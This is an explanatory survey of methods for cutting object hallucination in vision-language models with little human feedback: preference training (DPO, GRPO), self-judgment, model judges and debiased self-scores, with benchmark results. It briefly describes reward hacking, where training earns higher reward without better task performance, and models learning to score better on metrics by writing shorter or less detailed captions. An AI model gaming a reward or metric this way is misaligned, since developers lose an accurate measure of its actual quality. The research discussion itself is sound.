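# Aligning vision-language models with little human feedback: methods and their limits

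## Vision-language models, preference training and the cost of human feedback

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Papers also call these models large vision-language models (LVLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs). A common fault of VLMs is hallucination, a statement in the answer that the image contradicts or does not support. Developers can reduce hallucination by having people mark the mistakes and then training the model on those marks. Detailed marking is slow and expensive, so since about 2023 researchers have tried to replace it with the model's own judgment, another model's judgment, or a check computed from the image.

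For example, a VLM might be given a photograph of a desk with only an open laptop and a white cup on it, and write the caption, "An open laptop sits beside a white cup, with a computer mouse to its right." The caption is fluent and mostly true, but there is no mouse in the photograph. The VLM has added an object that one would expect to find next to a laptop.

### The parts of a VLM

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides the typical VLM into three modules. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts them into a form the language model can take in, and the language model writes the answer.

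LLaVA, an open model on which much of the later research builds, shows the design at its simplest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took their encoder from CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with their captions. The encoder produces a grid of vectors $Z$, each describing a patch of the image, and the connector is a single matrix $W$:

$$H = W \cdot Z$$

The vectors in $H$ have the same length as the vectors that stand for words, and the language model then treats them the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen 2.5 VL, a later open model, as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token" (a token is a word or piece of a word). Its successor, Qwen3-VL, keeps the three modules. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small two-layer network merges each 2×2 block of image features into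 one token.

The modules differ greatly in size. Yin and colleagues count 1.9 billion parameters in the original Qwen-VL's encoder, 0.08 billion in its connector and 7.7 billion in its language model. So about four-fifths of the parameters were trained on text alone before any training on images.

Most VLMs still follow LLaVA's layout, but a few recent models drop the encoder and pass image patches almost directly to the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) cites two large examples, Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling. In the experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), encoder-free models did worse on visual understanding than models with an encoder, even at the same total number of parameters.

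Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen in both. They first adjusted only the matrix $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then adjusted $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these examples without access to the images, using the captions and coordinates of labeled boxes that came with the photographs in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes.

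### Why the mouse appears

A VLM writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the prompt and the words so far:

$$p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}, x_{<i})$$

The text "An open laptop sits beside a white cup, with a computer" makes "mouse" a very likely next word. This expectation from text alone is called the language prior. The image vectors should lower the probability of "mouse", since no patch of the photograph contains one, but their influence can be too weak.

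The problem is older than today's VLMs. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the previous words alone, then compared captioning systems' errors with both models' predictions. For a picture without a fork, one system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model ranked "fork" as the most likely next word. Among the systems they tested, those that hallucinated more also tended to make errors like the text-only model's.

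Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a related pattern in four VLMs. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, and in pictures of dining tables, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. A language prior could explain this, but so could a visual habit learned from the same photographs. Frequency counts alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, so Rohrbach and colleagues' comparison is more direct evidence.

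Researchers have proposed several reasons why vision-language models rely more on text than on images. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, point out that the language model is pretrained without images. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, add that hallucination can occur even when the language model is factually reliable and the image encoder's output is good, because the combined system gives priority to text. Training data can also directly teach a model to describe objects that are not in the image. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, note that random cropping, a routine way to vary training images, may remove an object that the caption still mentions.

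The encoder may also cause errors. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), CLIP-type encoders keep high-level meaning but discard texture and fine spatial structure. Feedback that teaches the language model to rely more on its image vectors can't restore details those vectors lack.

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes captions that contradict the image from captions that the image doesn't support. The photograph shows the whole desk with no mouse on it, so it contradicts the caption that mentions one. If the caption mentioned a printer in the next room, the photograph could neither confirm nor refute it. Both count as hallucination here.

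### Alignment, and how researchers measure it

In AI research generally, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. The VLM literature uses the word more narrowly. For Amirloo and colleagues a primary goal is to bring answers closer to the information in the image. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment*, include safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, asked their annotators to prefer the more honest answer and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer contained a hallucination. In practice most of the reported results concern faithfulness to the image, and often only faithfulness about which objects are present. (Some papers also use "alignment" for the fitting of image vectors to word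 vectors, as in LLaVA's first training stage. That sense has nothing to do with preferences.)

The most common measure, CHAIR, comes from Rohrbach and colleagues. A program looks in the caption for 80 types of COCO object and their synonyms, then checks each against the human labels and human captions for that photograph. It yields two figures, and lower is better for both:

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

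The desk caption mentions a laptop, a cup and a mouse, one of which is invented, so its CHAIR-I is 1/3, and it counts toward CHAIR-S as one caption with an invented object. An invented stapler would not have changed either score, because CHAIR covers only the fixed list of COCO objects, a limit that *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) notes.

The score also depends heavily on the prompt. LLaVA's CHAIR-S was 32.7% when Li and colleagues asked it for "a short caption" and 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description", with the average caption growing from 64 to 91 words. InstructBLIP had the lowest rates in their comparison, and its captions were only about eight words long. A model can therefore improve its CHAIR score by writing less. Current practice, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), is to ask for a detailed description and allow up to 512 tokens, which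 makes very short captions less likely but does not remove the effect.

Object HalBench makes the same kind of comparison on detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues run it with eight differently worded prompts to make the results more stable. They report the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated object and the share of object mentions that are hallucinated.

POPE, which Li and colleagues proposed as an alternative to CHAIR, replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a mouse in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. For the rest, the test picks absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that usually appear with the objects shown. The last setting is the hardest, and might include a question about a mouse when the image shows a laptop but no mouse. The full benchmark has 27,000 questions over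 three image collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

POPE scores also need careful interpretation. On the random setting, LLaVA answered "Yes" to 95% of the questions. Its accuracy was 54%, barely above chance, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, looked respectable at 68.7.

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks more than objects. It uses ChatGPT to pick out the descriptive parts of an answer and break them into minimal statements, or atomic facts. A separate vision model then decides whether the image supports each fact, and the score is the share it accepts. One could break the desk caption into seven facts: there is a laptop, it is open, there is a cup, it is white, the two are side by side, there is a mouse, and the mouse is on the right. Five are correct, for a score of about 0.71.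 The method needs no reference caption, but it relies on models to judge the facts, and the best verifier that Jing and colleagues tested agreed with human annotators on 85% of facts.

### Training on preferences

Most of the methods below start with preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In the desk example, the better answer $y_w$ could be the caption without its last clause, and the worse answer $y_l$ could be the full caption, which mentions the mouse.

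The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a model that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ (here image and text together) a score $r(x,y)$. Its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better answer's score rises above the other's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the VLM to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Beyond them training may find reward hacking, a higher reward without better performance of the task. Sun and colleagues met this early: their reward model was itself a VLM that sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, so they supplied it with human-written captions to check answers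 against.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective, reward minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the ratio of an answer's probability under the VLM in training, $\pi_\theta$, to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that when the VLM is optimal under this objective, the reward is

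$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term with $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss then gives a loss for the VLM itself, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

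For each answer, the loss uses the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the better answer's ratio grows relative to the worse answer's. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the caption without the mouse while halving that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

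The DPO formula doesn't depend on who marked the pair. If a judge prefers the caption with the invented mouse, DPO will make invented mice more probable just as efficiently. The formula also applies to every difference between the two captions, not only the mouse. If the better caption is also shorter or more formal, training pushes the model toward those traits too.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from scores instead of pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning in text. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers, each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and the method computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

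$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

An answer's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable, with a cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the VLM writes four captions for a photo of a desk with no mouse on it. One caption doesn't mention a mouse and earns a reward of 1, while the other three do and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct caption has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four captions mention a mouse and earn 0, no reward differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

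GRPO uses the group average in place of the value model, a second network of similar size that the earlier method PPO has to train. But GRPO needs many samples per question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage depends entirely on its value relative to the other answers in its group.

In best-of-N selection, the model generates N candidates, a scorer rates them, and the user receives the top one. The model's weights don't change, but every answer requires extra computation. Yang and colleagues apply the method sentence by sentence, generating each new set of candidates as continuations of the last chosen sentence. The ratings can also be used for training, with the highest-rated candidate as $y_w$ and the lowest as $y_l$.

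### Where the labels come from

DPO, GRPO and best-of-N all require judgments of a model's outputs. The available sources of these judgments can be roughly ordered from the most human effort to the least.

| Who or what judges | What the judgment is, for the desk caption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person, span by span | Deletes the clause about the mouse | Yu and colleagues: 1,400 prompts, on average 2.65 corrected segments per answer |
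| A person, on whole answers | Picks the better of two captions | Sun and colleagues: 10,000 comparisons for $3,000 |
| A stronger model | Grades or compares captions | GPT-4V grading answers from 12 VLMs for the VLFeedback dataset, which Amirloo and colleagues review |
| A peer model | Grades or compares captions, with abilities close to those of the model in training | An open VLM judging another open VLM |
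| The model itself | Gives a score to the word "Yes" when asked whether the caption is accurate | Yang and colleagues |
| A calculation on the image | Measures how well caption and picture match | The CLIP similarity in Zhou and colleagues' reward |

Sun and colleagues paid thirty cents per comparison, but human ranking has problems besides its price. A ranking records that one caption is better without locating the error in the other, and when two long answers each have their own mistakes, annotators may not agree on which is better. Having annotators correct the wrong spans solves this but takes each annotator more work. As Amirloo and colleagues point out, most preference datasets also contain answers from other models or from an earlier state of the same one, so they fit the model less well as it changes. Collecting new human labels for every round of training is expensive, whereas a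 model judge (a VLM that scores or compares answers in place of a person) can supply new labels whenever they are needed.

The cheaper sources of feedback are less independent of the model being trained. The language prior that put the mouse in the caption is still present when the same model rates it. Another model may have a similar prior if it was trained on similar text. A calculation on the image can avoid this weakness, but it may test only one narrow property.

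Methods that use "no human feedback" still rely on human data, though they don't need people to make new judgments of the model's own answers. Zhou and colleagues collect no new human preferences, but their method takes about 13,000 images and prompts from LLaVA's instruction data, which GPT-4 wrote from COCO's captions and bounding boxes. It also scores sentences with CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

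Researchers take four broad positions on whether and how to replace human judgment. Some hold that a VLM can detect its own errors well enough to correct them, at least after an adjustment for its language prior. Others would use a different model as the judge. A third group prefers checks computed from the image, and a fourth argues for keeping some human labels, but fewer and more precise ones.

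They disagree on four questions. Do model judges' scores depend on the image, or mostly on whether the text sounds plausible? Does training on the judges' feedback make a VLM use the image better? When the improved model produces the labels for its next round of training, do those labels stay accurate? How much of the reported gain is greater accuracy or safety, and how much comes from shorter answers, favorable prompts or the choice of benchmark?

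## The case for letting a model check its own answers

The least expensive way to judge a VLM's answers is to have the same VLM check them. After the model writes a caption, a program asks it about the caption's claims and uses its replies to choose which captions training should favor. This looks circular, because the language prior that led the model to mention a mouse that wasn't on the desk is still present when it checks the caption. Defenders reply that checking one claim is much easier than writing a long description, and that feedback from the model itself never requires it to describe details it cannot make out in the image.

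### The gap between writing and checking

In the desk caption, the words already written make the VLM more likely to write "mouse" next. When asked "Is there a mouse in the image?", the model instead chooses between "Yes" and "No", with no half-finished sentence to complete.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter successor to LLaVA, describe 500 random COCO photographs, and used CHAIR to find the objects it had invented. For each one, they asked the same model "Is there a/an x in the image?" and deleted the object from the caption if the answer was "No". After these deletions CHAIR-S was 36.0%, down from 49.0%, and CHAIR-I was 9.3%, down from 14.3%. The model's weights didn't change, so it must have had information about the image that its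 captions didn't reflect.

The experiment covered only objects that CHAIR had already marked as invented, so a model that answered "No" to everything would have received a perfect score. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) partly address this gap in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*. They checked by hand 100 short questions drawn from each model's own outputs. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether an object was present, its "No" answers were right 94% of the time and its "Yes" answers 97% of the time. It did worse on relations between objects (77% and 74%) and on attributes such as color (80% and 82%). *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) reports similar reliability for the same model. On 3,407 samples, the model's labels for its own text agreed 87.4% of the time with the automatic checker of AMBER, a hallucination benchmark.

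These percentages are compatible with missing most of the errors. If 14.3 of every 100 objects mentioned are invented, bringing the rate down to 9.3% means deleting about 5.5 of them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, then, the model confirmed roughly three out of five of its own inventions. If it also confirmed every real object, about 91% of its "Yes" answers would still be correct, simply because most objects in a caption are real. (COCO's labels are incomplete, so a few of the "inventions" may actually be in the photographs.)

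DPO can train a model without a full list of errors because it needs only the correct ranking within each pair of captions. If a checker catches two-fifths of the invented objects and seldom flags a real one, the caption with more flags will usually be the worse one, which provides a usable signal over tens of thousands of pairs. The argument for self-judgment is strongest here because the model doesn't have to be a good judge in absolute terms.

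### The trouble with stronger teachers

Chen and colleagues argue that having a model learn from a more capable one, instead of checking its own answers, can make hallucination worse, even though the more capable model would catch more errors. In their illustration, a teacher model's description of a room includes a mouse near a laptop, a green glass object in a corner and a floor lamp in the background. A weaker student can't detect these things in its image vectors, so it can lower its training loss only by predicting such details from the text. In their words, it "learns to guess rather than to see", and it starts adding details of its own, such as a mirror, a poster and a blue wall.

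In one test, researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 10,000 image descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B. Although Qwen had a higher F1 score on POPE (88.91, against LLaVA's 85.87), training on its descriptions lowered LLaVA's score, and more data lowered it further. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA's descriptions with at least one hallucination rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. Fine-tuning on the same number of LLaVA's own unfiltered descriptions left that share almost unchanged, at 30.6%.

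Some of the doubling probably comes from length, since a longer description has more chances to include an error. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented also rose, from 7.6% to 9.2%, and description length can't affect POPE, which involves no descriptions. More importantly, the student was copying the teacher's text. If the teacher only picked the better of two captions written by the student, the student wouldn't be trained to copy mentions of objects it can't detect, such as a floor lamp. The result is therefore good evidence against imitating stronger models but much weaker evidence against using them as judges.

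Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, make a related objection that concerns wording. They took 200 hallucinated captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and prepared two corrections of each, one by GPT-4V and one by LLaVA itself, which they had told where the errors were. They then compared how probable LLaVA found each correction and the original caption, per token:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{L_{\text{corr}}}\log P(y_{\text{corr}}\mid x) - \frac{1}{L_{\text{init}}}\log P(y_{\text{init}}\mid x)$$

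Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The margin $\mathcal{M}$ was close to zero for LLaVA's own corrections but clearly negative for GPT-4V's, so LLaVA would rarely have written anything like GPT-4V's corrections. DPO acts on every difference between two answers, so a good part of the training on GPT-4V's text goes into learning style. *IRIS* (2026) describes a similar "learnability gap" and avoids it by ranking the model's own answers according to the log-probabilities the model assigns them.

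Wording had a large effect. Training on 5,200 pairs with GPT-4V's corrections reduced LLaVA's CHAIR-S from 51.4% to 38.4%, while training with LLaVA's own corrections reduced it to 12.2%.

In Lim and colleagues' method, LLaVA writes the captions but other models find every error, so their label for the feedback, "Self", is only partly accurate. A parser first breaks the caption into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, look for each object, and two large Qwen3-VL models settle disagreements between the detectors and check the attributes and relations. LLaVA receives the list of errors, rewrites the caption and adds missing details. The new caption goes through the same checks, and LLaVA gets up to three attempts. The final caption and the original form the preference pair. The result supports training a model on its own wording, but doesn't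 test whether the model can find its own errors.

The method also lowered some scores. AMBER's coverage score, the share of an image's objects that a description mentions, fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the total score on MME, a broad test of perception and recognition, fell from 1,528 to 1,364, and the score on its text-reading section fell from 132.5 to 72.5.

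### Online self-calibration

Chen and colleagues' own method, OSCAR, does use the model's judgment. It builds captions with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, and treats each sentence as a move. The search tries many continuations and uses their outcomes to update the values of earlier moves.

1. At each point in the caption, the model samples several candidates for the next sentence. The search spends most of its effort on sentences that have done well so far, but also gives rarely tried ones a chance.
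2. The same model then receives the image, one candidate sentence $a$ and the question whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the image. The process reward is the probability of a clean verdict: $r_{\text{proc}}(a) = p(\text{"No"} \mid \text{image}, \text{question about } a)$.
3. The model completes the caption from that sentence onward, and a program compares the objects in the complete caption with COCO's labels. If the caption names an object that the labels don't contain, the outcome reward is 0. Otherwise the model grades the caption from 0 to 10 for logic, fluency and lack of repetition, and the outcome reward is the grade divided by 10.
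4. The sum of the two rewards is the sentence's value, and the search passes it back to the sentences before. A sentence such as "The desk is set up for work" may be true and still lose value, because the sentences that tend to follow it list equipment that isn't there.
5. The best complete caption and the worst one form a preference pair. So do each sentence on the best path and its weakest alternative, if their values differ enough. DPO trains the model on about 120,000 such pairs, and the updated model begins again at step 1.

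Over three rounds, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S fell from 49.0% to 32.0%, then 28.6%, then 27.6%. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, rose from 32.5 to 34.6, but its coverage on AMBER fell from 49.6% to 45.7%. The 13-billion-parameter version improved far more on CHAIR-S, from 44.8% to 5.4%, but lost about a point on MM-Vet. The smaller model's POPE score hardly changed (85.87 to 86.22), which fits the idea that training mostly taught the model to use in its writing an ability it already had.

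However, step 3 is not self-judgment, because COCO's labels are human annotations. Chen and colleagues' ablations show how much the results depend on this step. After one round of training with the tree search and the model's own sentence checks, but without the outcome reward, CHAIR-S was 45.6%. With the outcome reward but no sentence checks it was 44.0%, and with both it was 32.0%. The model's checks alone accounted for 3.4 points of the 17-point reduction. This may understate their contribution, since a baseline in the main comparison, which used the same hallucination reward with a simpler search, reached 38.4%. Either way, the headline figures come from combining self-judgment with human object labels.

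### Checking long answers with short questions

Han and colleagues come closer to a method that needs only the model. The VLM writes three detailed descriptions of each of 50,000 COCO images, without using the dataset's captions or labels. A program picks out the nouns that name objects, turns each into a question such as "Is there a knife in the image?", and asks the same VLM. The description that gets fewer "No" answers becomes the preferred one, and the program drops ties. The full desk caption would get one "No", for the mouse, and the caption without its last clause would get none.

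Another 18,328 items start from questions about images. The model describes the image before answering, which produces enough text to check. GPT-4 then splits this text into claims about attributes and relations and rephrases them as yes-or-no questions. The pipeline needs GPT-4 for this step, but GPT-4 does not judge whether the claims are true.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 53.6% to 4.7% on Object HalBench and from 36.4% to 10.3% on AMBER, while coverage fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved much less, from 15.1% to 11.5% on Object HalBench and from 26.6% to 25.2% on AMBER. One plausible reason is that a better model makes fewer of the errors that its own short answers can expose.

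Counting "No" answers also favors captions that make fewer claims, since they have fewer chances to be wrong. When Han and colleagues required the preferred caption to contain at least as many claims as the other, they lost 53% of their pairs. The original procedure had therefore taught the model to prefer the caption with fewer claims in about half of the pairs. Under the stricter rule, coverage rose to 57.8%, above the untrained model's, but 25.9% of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 10.3% under the original rule.

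Training on "No" counts also seems to have changed how the model answers questions. AMBER scores its yes-or-no questions by how well a model detects false statements. On questions about relations, LLaVA-1.5-7B's recall rose from 60.2% to 86.8%, but its precision fell from 72.0% to 54.5% and its accuracy from 73.9% to 64.5%, because it rejected many more true statements than before. Its F1 over all AMBER questions still improved from 74.7 to 85.2, mainly because it got better at answering "No" when asked about absent objects.

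### Self-feedback without questions

A program can also read the model's confidence directly. *RLSF-V*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has the model generate several different answers and computes a confidence signal for each answer from the model's logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities. The signal focuses on the words where hallucinations usually occur, such as nouns and verbs. Training then favors the more confident answers. With a dataset on the order of 10,000 examples, the method is competitive with methods that rely on human labels or on other models.

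This premise looks weaker than Chen and colleagues', which is that the model does better when answering a separate question than when writing a caption. It looks weaker because the language prior can inflate the model's confidence in a word as it writes. The method works to the extent that the model assigns invented words a lower probability, on average, than accurate ones.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents APASI, a method that doesn't require judging answers. It treats the model's own description as the better answer, errors included, and adds more errors to make a worse one.

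The additions have to resemble real hallucinations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, 67.9% of the invented objects were among the five that most often accompany an object actually shown. So the program first counts which objects appear together across all of the model's descriptions. It then picks about a fifth of the sentences in a description to replace, favoring later ones because hallucinations cluster near the end. For each, it chooses an unmentioned object that often accompanies those in the description and starts a new sentence with it, such as "A mouse appears". The model finishes the sentence without access to the image, so only the language prior guides it.

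APASI's results depend heavily on how the injected sentences are made. The standard version reduced CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 38.1% using 23,000 pairs. When it injected random objects instead of ones likely to appear alongside those already described, the figure was 44.4%. When the model wrote the new sentences without any object to start from, CHAIR-S rose to 66.7%, worse than before training, because many of those sentences happened to be true. The standard version can have the same problem, because it ensures only that the injected object is missing from the description, not that it is missing from the photograph.

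Three rounds of training, with fewer injected sentences each time, lowered CHAIR-S to 31.7%, and a single round on 130,000 pairs lowered it to 23.2%. The method also lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 44.4% to 23.8%. On POPE, though, LLaVA's F1 score fell from 85.9 to 85.6 with the basic version and to 85.0 with the other two. Lu and colleagues attribute this to APASI training the model to write descriptions, not to answer yes-or-no questions. In support, they show that the trained models score 87.0 to 87.4 when the prompt is "Describe the image and answer the question." But the untrained model scores 86.9 with the same prompt, so most of the recovery comes from the prompt. Better captions evidently don't make a model a better checker, which matters for any method that would use the improved model to check its next captions.

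### Errors that the writer and the checker share

Suppose the desk had a dark, rounded coaster on it, and the image encoder produced nearly the same vectors for the coaster as for a mouse. Those vectors would lead the model to mention a mouse in the caption and to answer "Yes" when asked "Is there a mouse in the image?" Asking a short question removes the influence of the surrounding text, but it can't add visual information, and neither can a majority vote among several answers from the same model. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a significant portion of hallucinations remains undetectable because of the model's limited capacity. In one of their failure cases, a parking meter charges $4 an hour, but LLaVA read $4.20 before training and $7.23 after it.

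The belief that checking is easier than solving comes largely from text. Solving an equation may take many steps, while checking a solution only takes substituting it back in. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that questions about images often lack this advantage, because checking an answer requires finding the same detail in the image as answering did. They tested six small open VLMs on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

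Leniency alone could produce that figure, so Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. When the models solved the questions again without seeing the wrong answers, they repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. Shared errors of perception or medical knowledge therefore explain this pattern much better than the influence of a proposed answer.

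False acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general benchmarks. Answers about medical images are also short, which leaves little room for errors that come from fluent writing. The model will mostly repeat the remaining errors when it looks again. Long captions of everyday scenes contain many more errors that a model can remove when asked a short question, so Jin and colleagues' results and Chen and colleagues' results can both be right.

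Jin and colleagues' remedy keeps the defenders' central idea of asking a narrow question. The model produces a rival answer and turns the disagreement into a small visual test. It runs the test without seeing either answer, then decides which one the result supports. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the proposed answer. An early version of the test withdrew 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones, so most of the shared errors survived even a well-designed question. Better visual perception also helps. In *When to Rethink* (2026), InternVL3 models checked Qwen2.5-VL's answers, and the stronger checkers improved its accuracy more, a benefit unavailable to a model that checks itself.

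VLMs also tend to answer "Yes". In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B did so more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where "Yes" was correct about half the time. *VaPR* (2025) reports the same tendency in versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. These benchmarks test fine distinctions, such as between two captions with the same words in a different order. The bias must be milder when the question is only whether an object is present, because LLaVA-1.5-7B has an F1 of 86 on POPE, where always answering "Yes" would give only about 67.

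The harm from this bias depends on the method. Han and colleagues count "No" answers, so a bias toward "Yes" hides errors. In OSCAR's question, "Yes" means that the sentence contains an invention, so the same bias would penalize accurate sentences. A constant bias doesn't affect methods that rank answers by the probability of "Yes", because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. But a bias that varies with the content can change the order. If a laptop in the picture makes "Yes" more probable for a mouse than for a stapler, whether or not either is there, an answer that invents a mouse can outscore one that correctly mentions a stapler. One can estimate this bias by asking the same question without the image, then subtract it from the score.

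## Removing language bias from a model's self-judgment

In August 2025, Yang and colleagues built a working method from the idea of subtracting a score obtained without the image. This blind score is the "Yes" score a model gives a sentence when the image is missing. It can depend only on how plausible the sentence sounds, so it is a rough estimate of the language prior.

### How much of a "Yes" comes from the text

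Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs and measured the accuracy of each description with FaithScore. They asked the model, "Is the description accurate?", recorded the logit of "Yes", and repeated the question without the image. They compared the results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the descriptions in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. They did the same for two other VLMs.

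| Correlation of self-judgment with | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithScore | 0.673 | 0.629 | 0.750 |
| Blind score | 0.273 | 0.371 | 0.296 |

The first row supports self-judgment because descriptions that a model rates highly tend to be more accurate. The second row is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Plausible sentences are often true, so even a judge that relied only on the image would sometimes agree with the blind score. Subtracting the blind score helps only if, among descriptions with the same ordinary score, those with a higher blind score are less accurate.

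If we treat the correlations as ordinary linear ones and predict LLaVA's FaithScore from both scores, the blind score gets a negative weight only when its own correlation with FaithScore is below a rough threshold of 0.18 (0.673 × 0.273). Yang and colleagues don't report that correlation, nor the one between the corrected score and FaithScore, so the evidence for subtracting the blind score has to come from their experiments with captions and training.

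### The debiased score

For each sentence $a$, the model computes a score $s_{\text{img}}(a)$ with the image and a score $s_{\text{blind}}(a)$ without it. Both are the sum of the logits for "Yes" and "yes". The debiased score is

$$S(a) = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{img}}(a) - \alpha\,s_{\text{blind}}(a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Rearranging the terms gives

$$S(a) = s_{\text{img}}(a) + \alpha\,\big[s_{\text{img}}(a) - s_{\text{blind}}(a)\big]$$

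so a sentence gets a bonus in proportion to how much the image raised its score.

Suppose the model is choosing between two sentences about the desk. Sentence A, "A computer mouse lies beside the laptop", scores 6.0 with the image and 5.5 without it. Sentence B, "A white cup stands beside the laptop", scores 5.5 with the image and 3.0 without it. A has the higher ordinary score, although the model invented the mouse. With $\alpha = 1$, the debiased score is 2 × 6.0 − 5.5 = 6.5 for A and 2 × 5.5 − 3.0 = 8.0 for B, so the model chooses B. The image adds 2.5 to B's score but only 0.5 to A's, so B ranks higher whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.25.

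Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, worked out the probability theory behind a similar correction. Their score for a caption $t$ is the probability that a VLM would write it for an image $i$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(t\mid i) \propto P(i\mid t)\,P(t)$$

The first factor measures how well the caption accounts for the image, and the second measures how common the caption is regardless of the image. Dividing by $P(t)$ would remove the language prior completely. Lin and colleagues instead divide by $P(t)^{a}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. In logarithms, this means subtracting $a$ times the blind score.

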